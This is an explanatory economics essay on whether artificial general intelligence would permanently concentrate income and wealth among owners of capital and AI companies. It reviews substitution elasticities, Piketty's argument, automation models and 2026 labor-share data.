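# Will AGI permanently concentrate wealth among owners of capital and AI companies?

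## The question and the economics behind it

If machines could do every job that people do, employers would have little reason to pay people, and the income that now goes to workers would go to whoever owned the machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform all the tasks people can perform. The worry is that its arrival would make this shift happen once and for good, so that the people who owned capital and AI companies at that moment, and later their heirs, would hold nearly everything. The claim has four parts, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

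- Wages fall: an hour of work buys less than it used to.
- Labor's share falls: workers together receive a smaller part of total income, whether or not their pay goes up.
- Ownership concentrates: fewer people hold the machines, land and companies that earn the rest.
- The result is permanent: nothing that happens later undoes it.

None of these implies the next. A war that destroyed most of a country's factories would lower wages, because workers would have less to work with, but it could leave the split of income between workers and owners unchanged. Labor's share can also vanish without income becoming unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell (an economist) and Patel (a podcaster), describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital, AI entrepreneurs compete with one another, and citizens share the proceeds equally. Incomes there are equal even though almost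 nobody lives by working, but a great deal then depends on who controls the state.

Wealth has also become less concentrated before. In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty (2015) estimates that the richest 1% of Europeans owned around 50–60% of all wealth before the First World War, compared with roughly 20–30% for the richest 1% in Europe and the United States a century later. He attributes the decline to war damage, nationalization, inflation and unusually fast postwar growth. "Permanent" concentration could mean that wealth stays concentrated while the families at the top keep changing, or that the same owners keep their lead forever. In the models Piketty uses, families keep moving up and down even when concentration is very high, because of investment luck, the number of heirs and differences in how much they save.

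### What the shares count

The labor share is the part of total income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, uses a sawmill to show how statisticians separate them. The mill's capital income is its lumber sales minus the cost of the logs and everything it pays its employees. Lenders take some of this income as interest, the government takes some in profit taxes, and shareholders get the rest or leave it in the company. Self-employed people's income is harder to classify. A farmer's earnings, for example, are partly pay for work and partly a return on the farm, and no data exist to separate the two.

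The capital share also depends on whether it is measured before or after depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out or goes out of date. Rognlie gives the example of an industry that runs on short-lived software. Its gross capital share, measured before depreciation, is high, but its net share may be low because the owners must keep paying engineers to replace the software. AI hardware also loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. A boom in data centers can therefore raise the gross capital share much more than the net share, which reflects what owners have left to spend.

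Lab equity, meaning shares in the companies that build the most capable AI models, is only one kind of capital, and most owners of capital hold little or none of it directly. When Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, much of the new AI wealth was in private markets that only large investors could enter. They also note that the developers of a new technology have usually captured less of the profit than the owners of the things it makes more useful. Railroads, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them. Owners of capital and AI companies could therefore fare quite differently.

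Full automation goes further than AGI. It means that AI and robots can produce goods, and more machines, without human labor. A system able to think through any job would still need robots, power and factories on a large scale to reach that point. Trammell and Patel's version requires that it be technically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital be abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and Trammell and Patel add that wages might be very high. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept and prefers to think of a continuum of ever stronger AI. Much of the economics applies equally well on his view, because it depends on how easily machines can replace people, which is a matter of degree.

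### Hammers, hands and the elasticity of substitution

For most of economic history, more machines have meant better-paid workers, because machines are of little use without people to operate them. A third hammer barely increases one person's output, but an extra worker in a workshop full of idle hammers adds a lot. As capital accumulates, the return on each further unit therefore falls and wages rise.

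The owners' total income could then rise or fall, since they have more capital but earn less on each unit of it. Trammell and Patel picture a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If one owner digs a new well, that owner earns more. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that they earn less in total than when they started, and the people who drink the water gain instead.

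The elasticity of substitution determines which of the two effects is larger. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, economists call capital and labor gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises the capital share. When it is below 1, they are gross complements, and accumulating capital lowers the capital share. When it is exactly 1, accumulating capital leaves the share unchanged.

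The standard way to put numbers on this is the constant-elasticity production function, which Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace to work by Robert Solow in 1956. In its simplest form it is

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, σ is the elasticity and a sets the starting split. If capital and labor each earn what their last unit adds to output, then capital income divided by labor income equals a/(1−a) multiplied by (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

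The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 40 to 60. Capital per worker then rises tenfold while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to a tenth of its starting value. With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is zero and the ratio doesn't change. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half and the ratio grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

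| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6% | +56% | +144% | −98% |
| 1 | 40% | +151% | +151% | −75% |
| 2 | 68% | +248% | +86% | −41% |

Wages rise in every row, even where workers' share of income falls. With an elasticity of 2, that share drops from 60% to 32%, but workers still earn 86% more than before because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share.

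A rising capital share can also remain far below 100%. With an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 800-fold before labor's share fell to 5%, and by then the wage would be twelve times its starting level. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, makes the general point that if labor keeps some value, the capital share can approach 100% only if capital grows without limit. That requires the next machine always to earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, every new machine has to return 33%, however many already exist. This hurdle is probably lower than it looks, since the progress that makes old hardware obsolete also makes new hardware cheaper for the same work, but easy substitution of capital for labor is not enough to meet it.

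Albrecht's other route to a labor share of zero is perfect substitution (an infinite elasticity), which he says makes labor worthless however much capital there is. In the formula above, though, with an infinite elasticity, the tenfold increase in capital cuts labor's share to 13% and leaves the wage unchanged. No elasticity makes wages fall in this example, because only the amount of capital changes and the set of tasks machines can do stays fixed. When a machine takes over work that only people could do before, the production function itself changes, and wages can then rise or fall.

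### Piketty's claim and the evidence on the past

Piketty's 2013 book, *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, is the best-known argument that wealth tends to concentrate among people who already own capital. The rich save more of their income, and they earn higher returns because large fortunes can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. The largest American university endowments, for instance, earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. The capital of the rich therefore grows faster than everyone else's, and on the usual reading of the book, inequality keeps rising until a war or an heir who squanders the fortune interrupts it.

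Faster-growing fortunes alone don't produce this result. Concentrated ownership of something creates much income inequality only if it earns a large part of total income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, yet hardly anyone's place in the income distribution depends on it. The spiral also requires capital and labor to be gross substitutes. If they are gross complements, the saving of the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages, and the capital share shrinks as the fortunes grow.

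Piketty accepted the logic in 2015 but gave it little weight. In the standard model with a single good, he wrote, an elasticity "somewhat larger than one" is the only way to explain why the stock of capital and the capital share had risen together in recent decades. He preferred other explanations, mainly real estate, energy and shifts in bargaining power, but allowed that robots might matter later. He added the decline of unions and competition between countries for investment in remarks reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2015). He also said that wealth inequality in his models settles at a finite level, a milder prediction than the endless divergence many readers took from the book. Trammell and Patel attribute to him a bolder view of history, in which capital has been highly substitutable for labor for hundreds of years.

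Most estimates for the past put the elasticity below 1, whichever version one uses. Of 31 sources in an earlier survey, Rognlie found only five with a gross elasticity above 1. Gross figures also overstate the support for Piketty's argument, because it concerns income after depreciation, and the net elasticity is always lower than the gross one. Suppose capital depreciates by 5% a year and accumulation drives its gross return from 10% down to 8%. The gross return falls by a fifth, but the net return falls by two-fifths, from 5% to 3%. Using American figures for 2013, Rognlie puts the net elasticity at about three-quarters of the gross one, which leaves two of the 31 sources with a net elasticity above 1.

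Two larger surveys point the same way. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They argue that this average is too high because researchers can try many specifications and significant positive results are easier to publish, so the noisiest studies tend to report the largest elasticities. Correcting for that bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they think best lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Without this last adjustment, which they acknowledge rests on judgment, the estimate is 0.5.

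The broader record also fits low substitutability between capital and labor. Rognlie split the net capital share of income in the large rich economies from 1948 to 2010 into housing and everything else. Housing rose from roughly 3% of income to 9%, while the rest fell from 23% to 20%. Scarce, expensive housing does increase inequality, but not because machines accumulate and displace workers. Trammell and Patel also cite the history of growth. If labor had not been a bottleneck, capital could have sustained growth by itself, and each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

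The best evidence on the other side comes from particular kinds of capital. Elasticities tend to be higher for equipment than for buildings, and the survey Rognlie used lists estimates as high as 1.58 based on investment in computers, the kind of capital that matters most for AI. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman have argued that the elasticity for the whole economy is above 1 and that cheaper equipment has reduced labor's share around the world. Rognlie finds this unlikely, though less so than Piketty's version.

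All of these numbers describe machines that needed people to design, run or repair them. They give good reason to think that capital accumulation has mostly corrected itself so far, but they are a weak basis for predicting what happens once machines no longer need people. Albrecht, who disputes most of Trammell and Patel's conclusions, finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor.

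The present debate grew out of that possibility. In December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued in a blog post, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), that AI able to replace labor could freeze existing differences in wealth and power. In April 2025, he and Luke Drago expanded the argument into a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). Trammell and Patel brought Piketty into the debate that December, arguing that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

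## What economic models predict

In the examples so far, capital grew but the set of tasks that machines can do stayed the same. Models of AGI let that set grow. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students look confused. The main model covers mental work, though Korinek and Suh argue that computing also limits the automation of physical work. New occupations don't add tasks to the model, because it treats them as new combinations of the same basic tasks.

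### The race between automation and investment

Machines move up this ranking of tasks at an exponential pace. People and machines can both do the tasks that machines have reached, but only people can do those above. Because the tasks complement one another, each advance raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer of them. The first effect on wages is larger early on, and the second is larger later. In one illustration with ten units of capital per unit of labor, wages climb until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. The fall is complete when machines can do 91% of tasks, well before full automation.

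Investment pushes wages back up, because more capital makes the remaining human work scarce again. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, the outcome depends on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow 2% a year indefinitely. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow 12% but output grows 18%, so labor's share tends to zero even as pay keeps rising. (Their text gives this limit as one, but their growth rates imply zero.) If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse.

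If there is instead a limit to how hard a task humans can do, machines can eventually do every task that humans can, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. A worker then earns only as much as a unit of capital, which is a little over a third of the starting wage under the same parameter values.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
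| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

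The assumed dates come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The depth of the collapse also depends partly on an assumption, that one unit of capital replaces exactly one unit of labor in every automated task.

I'd be wrong to call the business-as-usual case safe for workers, even if human tasks really are endlessly complex.

In this model, machines advance at the same pace regardless of what workers earn. Trammell and Patel point out that if wages keep growing, automating the remaining work will eventually become profitable.

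Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarce. Automating research has the opposite effect. It improves technology, which raises the output of every worker and machine, so wages can start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but don't combine them in one model.

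In this model, computing is scarce after a sudden advance in AI and earns very high returns at first, but investors then build more of it until it earns the same as any other capital. This suggests that owners of AI hardware have only a temporary advantage over other owners of capital, though the adjustment could take a long time. The model assumes competitive markets, so it can't show whether AI companies could keep high profits by holding off rivals.

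### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. People value hospitality, crafts and live performance, but these may be supplementary.

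Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. People can still work alongside them, but an extra worker then adds only as much as the computing that worker saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Workers together earn A·H, which stops growing, and their share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. Supplementary work that stays with people pays even less than the computing that could replace them. If it paid more, firms would automate it.

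Restrepo puts the human brain's computing power at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the long-run potential of the world's computers at up to 10^54. Eight billion brains total about 10^28 at most, a negligible fraction of that potential. But his figure for existing computers, from a 2023 estimate, is only 10^21, so human brains then had at least 80,000 times as much computing power in total. Labor's share could therefore take a long time to approach zero, unless AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

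In this model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Restrepo argues that a representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This guarantee applies only to workers' total earnings, so some individuals could still earn less. If better algorithms arrive suddenly, people with skills that machines can't yet copy earn a large premium until machines catch up.

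Restrepo also compares against an economy with no computing or other capital. Korinek and Suh's result is consistent with Restrepo's, because in their model wages after full automation equal those in an economy where machines do nothing. Workers today earn more than that because they have machines to work with, so total wages could fall well below today's level without contradicting Restrepo.

He acknowledges that the guarantee fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, since the zone without AI would have to compete for them. The combined total of wages and income from those resources would still rise, but that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

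### Comparative advantage and subsistence wages

A common reply is that comparative advantage will keep people employed even if machines are better at everything, but their wages could still be very low. People have a comparative advantage in work where they give up less other output than machines would. Suppose a machine can make 100 chairs or 100 lamps an hour, and a person can make one chair or two lamps. If machines make both goods, one lamp trades for one chair, so the person can get two chairs for an hour's work by making lamps and trading them, instead of one by making chairs. But two lamps are worth only a fiftieth of what the machine makes in an hour, so if the machine rents for $5 an hour, the person earns 10 cents.

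In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) makes the same objection, that people can gain from trade and still earn too little to buy food. The trade also might not happen. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and another economist, Patel suggested that firms built around AI systems working thousands of times faster than people might find human workers too slow and unreliable to fit in, and Trammell agreed.

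Barnett, who wrote the article for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a standard production function with land:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1

AGI that can replace workers is in effect a huge addition to the labor supply. If software workers multiply faster than railroads and factories, each worker has less equipment to use and wages fall. Investment can fix that shortage, and AGI may speed up both construction and research, so Barnett thinks wages could stay high for many years.

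His long-run argument is that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines to the same land and energy pushes wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labor became scarcer. With AGI they could, because machines could keep working for less than it costs to feed a person.

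Barnett's personal guess is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. The formula suggests that scarcity of land alone would lower wages slowly at first. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at around 5% of world income. At that share, multiplying labor and capital tenfold lowers wages by only 11% if technology stands still, and halving wages takes a millionfold increase. Wages would fall further if resources took a larger share of income as they became scarce, but the formula assumes their share stays fixed.

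Full automation could raise or lower wages. It raises output but lowers labor's share of it, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. Adding robots that work exactly like people is like adding people, and a country whose population doubles needn't become poorer if its tools and resources double too. If capital still complements labor even slightly, more capital tends to raise wages. Wages fall if resources run short, or if owners move capital from equipment that helps workers to factories that run without them.

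Living standards can also be high when wages are low. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, partly through income from investments. This outcome depends on people having investments or receiving transfers. The three work at Mechanize, their company that automates jobs, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

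These models measure wages by what they can buy, so their predictions already account for falling prices. A worker's pay in dollars could fall while its purchasing power rose, if prices fell faster. But prices wouldn't all move together. Robots could make furniture very cheap while demand for land from data centers and solar farms raised the price of land, and with it food. Cheap automated goods would help people with savings more. Trammell told Patel that even a small amount saved could buy a great deal a year later if capital became productive enough to replace most workers.

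### What people buy when machines can make almost everything

Models that treat output as a single good leave out consumers' choice of what to buy, which could keep labor's share from collapsing. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas expects spending to move toward the relational sector, which consists of goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. As automation makes other goods cheaper, real incomes rise, and once people have enough of those goods, they spend more on teaching, care, hospitality and crafts.

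Imas uses farming as a precedent. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now. Food became cheaper and more plentiful, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it. Imas cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

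A relational job can be mostly automated. For example, machines might handle a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still pay extra to hear the result from a person. Imas also thinks that the desire for things others can't have is hard to satisfy, and that human-made goods satisfy it better than machine-made ones, a claim he has tested with art prints. He allows that labor's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial. Restrepo is more skeptical that people will insist on a human, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human.

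Trammell objects that machines will also make things nobody has thought of yet. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who expects that once automation satisfies everyone's demand for yurts, yogurt and horses, people will spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

The two views differ over how fast the value of automated goods falls as machines make more of them. If machines make 1,000 times as many goods but each becomes worth less than a thousandth as much, total spending on them falls and labor's share can rise. This has often happened in computing. Patel cites a finding by the economist Charles Jones that computing's share of the economy has declined even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. But he also notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent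 in mid-2026 than three years earlier, because better models had made more valuable uses possible.

Neither economist claims to know which effect will be larger. Trammell thinks new automated goods will most likely keep labor's share small, but he says they might not. Imas prefers to lay out scenarios and says economists lack the demand data to choose between them.

Investment is a further problem for the relational story, because a billionaire may spend heavily on human trainers and musicians but put most of their money into data centers. In Trammell's view, people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, and nearly all their spending will go to machines. Imas replies that if people had enough of what machines produce, returns on investment would fall, which would encourage the rich to consume more. Imas also argues that people usually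 seek wealth for status and then spend it. Both points may be right about most rich people, but a few exceptions could matter a great deal if their fortunes kept growing faster than everyone else's.

### How fortunes could keep pulling apart

That possibility is central to Trammell and Patel's case for permanence. They argue that after full automation, additional capital would be useful without additional workers, so rising wages would no longer correct inequality as they did in the past. If everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would stabilize at a very high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient for income of 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

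Persistent differences in saving or returns would push it higher still. Suppose a group owns 10% of all capital and its holdings grow 8% a year, while everyone else's grow 6%. The group owns about 42% after 100 years and 82% after 200. Even if everyone earns 10%, the same gap in growth arises when the group reinvests 80% of its income and the others reinvest 60%. The others' capital still grows about 340-fold in the first century.

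Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep earning higher returns. Today, founders without inherited wealth sometimes become richer than heirs. They would lose that chance if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by investors. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to bring in equipment that makes their workers more productive.

The arithmetic depends on the gap lasting for generations, and several things could close it:

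- **Equal returns.** AI could give small investors better advice and make private companies easier to value. By June 2026, Trammell expected broad investing to become easier over time, despite the recent growth of private markets.
- **Spending heirs.** Families and foundations have often spent large fortunes or invested them badly. Trammell and Patel think trusts could prevent this, and much longer lives would make inheritance less frequent.
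- **Shocks.** War, expropriation or a failed investment can wipe out a lead. Investors who take too much risk go bust, while those who take too little fall behind.
- **Taxes.** A tax that rises with wealth could cancel the difference in growth, if governments could enforce it.

Falling prices complicate the example too. Trammell notes that one robot might build 100 more in a year while the price of robots collapses. The owner's fortune could then grow enormously in number of robots but much less in what it could buy, especially if the owner wanted human services.

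Albrecht disputes an earlier step, the claim that labor's share goes to zero. He thinks that if capital can easily replace labor, capital's share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there, and he says Trammell and Patel skip this middle case. Capital would stop accumulating at that point because new machines would no longer earn enough to cover depreciation and give savers the return they require. Korinek and Suh rule this out in their main AGI scenarios by assuming that, after full automation, capital earns a gross return of 50% a year no matter how much of it there is, while depreciation is only 10%.

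Their version with a scarce resource supports Albrecht on this point. Returns to capital fall, accumulation stops, and labor keeps some share of income. But wages end up lower than they would without the scarcity, so a limit on capital's share doesn't necessarily protect workers' pay.

Fortunes could still diverge if capital received 70% of income. Families willing to save at returns that others found too low could buy a growing part of the capital. But workers would have the other 30% of income to save from, which would give people without inherited wealth a way to become owners.

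## What data, experiments and forecasts show so far

Labor's share of income should be falling if machines are already replacing workers on a large scale. In the United States it is at a record low, but most of the decline came before the current generation of AI.

### Labor's share of American income

The most widely quoted figure is the labor share for businesses outside farming, which was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information.

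The share fell again in the third quarter, to 1.6% (not percentage points) below its level a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). In the slightly broader sector that includes farms, it fell at an annual rate of 2.9% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Business Sector*, 2026). A similar fall outside farming would have lowered the share from 52.8% to about 52.4%.

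The Commerce Department's measure is lower still. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two measures differ mainly in what they cover. The bureau divides compensation by the value that nonfarm businesses add, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, and includes an estimate for self-employed people's work. The Commerce ratio counts only employees' compensation and divides it by the income of the whole economy, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which involves almost no labor.

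Neither measure subtracts depreciation, so short-lived AI hardware could explain part of the fall. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because corporate profits, which statisticians count after depreciation, have also reached a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Some economists doubt that labor's share of income has been in long decline. In 2013 American statisticians began to treat research and development as investment instead of an ordinary business expense. The change adds research spending to measured output but counts all the extra income as capital's, so labor's share shrinks as research grows. A World Economic Forum article (2016) reports that intellectual property rose from 8% of American investment in 1947 to 26% in 2013, and that counting it this way makes the decline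 in labor's share start much earlier than economists had thought. Imas told Patel that, according to work by the economist Andrew Atkeson, the share hasn't fallen at all if the accounting is kept constant. But that argument is about the long trend and can't easily explain a drop within the past year.

The timing also suggests that AI is not the main cause. Labor's share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 were gone long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Phillips quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital rose to a higher level around the time of the pandemic. Roytburg (2026) reports in *I don't think there's a floor* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind record profits largely predate the AI boom.

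Labor's share fell roughly 0.8 points over the past year, about twice the average yearly loss since 2000. AI could be part of the reason, but the series is noisy, and the broader version of it rose in the last quarter of 2025.

Labor's share is falling because output is growing faster than pay, not because pay has collapsed. Daco puts second-quarter compensation growth at 2.6%, which he calls flat to slightly down after inflation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7%, which implies that hourly pay grew about 2.9% before inflation.

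### Jobs and the investment boom

Most people who want work still have it. In June 2026 Imas told Patel that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age had been higher only around 2000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so this total is small even if every company gave the true reason.

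The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). They trace the gap to people employers never hired, so layoff figures may miss AI's effect on jobs. They name AI as one possible cause; others are overhiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates.

Employment can also stay high while automation makes people poorer. Imas gives the example of telephone operators, whose work American companies automated between 1920 and 1940. Most operators found other work, but at lower pay.

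The AI investment boom could also hurt workers without replacing any of them. In October 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued that AI investment crowds out investment that would employ more people. Roytburg describes how competition for capital from AI companies could raise long-term interest rates, making mortgages more expensive and leading builders to put up fewer houses. Much of the AI money also leaves the United States. Net imports of the large computers used in AI servers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. These imports count as American investment, but the wages for making the servers go to workers abroad.

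It's hard to say how large the crowding out is. Government debt and inflation also push up interest rates, and Goldman estimates that data centers have added 319,000 construction jobs above trend. The effect should fade when the investment boom does, so it's a poor argument for permanent concentration.

### Two tests of the models

Full automation requires machines that can be made without human labor, so one useful test is how much labor still goes into making computers. Trammell looks at the whole supply chain, because the final factory buys chips and other parts from companies that have workers of their own. He adds up how much of the finished product's price went to labor and how much to capital at every stage. He told Patel that capital's share for American computers and electronics, measured this way, has been very stable at around 50%.

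Within the industry itself, leaving out its suppliers, capital's share has grown, but labor still receives more. In 1987 capital received 14% of the value of production and labor received 35%. In 2024 capital received 30% and labor 50%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) and the bureau's matching series for labor. Purchased inputs made up the rest in both years. Excluding those inputs, capital's share rose from 29% to 38%.

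Computers became vastly cheaper and more powerful over those decades, and the companies that make them are among the heaviest users of computers, but people remained essential somewhere along the supply chain. This fits the standard view that capital and labor have been complements, and it means the economy is still far from having machines that build machines without people. That could still change rapidly later. Trammell expects the supply-chain share of some goods to reach 100% eventually, and a clear rise above 50% would be an early warning.

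The second test concerns the relational sector, where buyers pay partly for a human's involvement. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for physical art prints. Some participants bid on prints described as human-made and others on prints described as AI-made. The researchers also told some groups that there was only one copy and others that there were 500.

People paid much more for a unique human-made print than for a unique AI-made one. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. (In the interview with Patel, he went further than his written result and said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints.) He attributes the gap to people seeing anything made by AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

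The experiment supports the idea that human involvement has value in itself, but it covers only one kind of luxury, art, where one would most expect such a preference. It also can't show how much people would spend on human-made things if they were many times richer, which matters more for labor's share. Imas uses household budgets to address that question. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But those households were choosing among today's goods and services, and most of today's services have no good machine substitute.

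Another experiment gives less reason to expect that people will pay more for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 participants with real incentives read a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Only some of them knew that AI had written it. Participants said they preferred human writing, but most spent the same time and money on the story whether or not it carried an AI label (Abel and Johnson, Stuff, 2025).

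The preference for human work also depends on knowing who made it. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned that AI had made it. In a study described by Columbia Business School, participants generally couldn't tell lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol from AI imitations. The human works gained value when they were compared with AI, but not when AI wasn't mentioned. Sellers of human work would therefore need labels that buyers trust, though nurses and teachers who work in person can prove that a human is doing the work more easily than novelists can.

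### Who owns the shares

Wealth in the United States is much more unequal than income, and stock ownership is even more unequal. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42% held no stock.

For stocks, they calculate a Gini coefficient from the holdings of four groups of households in 2023:

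| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock held by households |
| --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.90. The true figure is probably higher, because holdings within the top 1% are very unequal.

These numbers give a rough idea of what full automation would do before fortunes had time to compound. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income went to capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. But the mix varies. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of it is their own homes, which don't help make chips, robots or energy. If stocks gained the most from automation, the Gini coefficient for income would move closer to the figure for stocks.

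Shares in private companies are even harder for ordinary people to buy. Trammell and Patel report that private companies accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in secret or unproven technology, which small investors cannot check.

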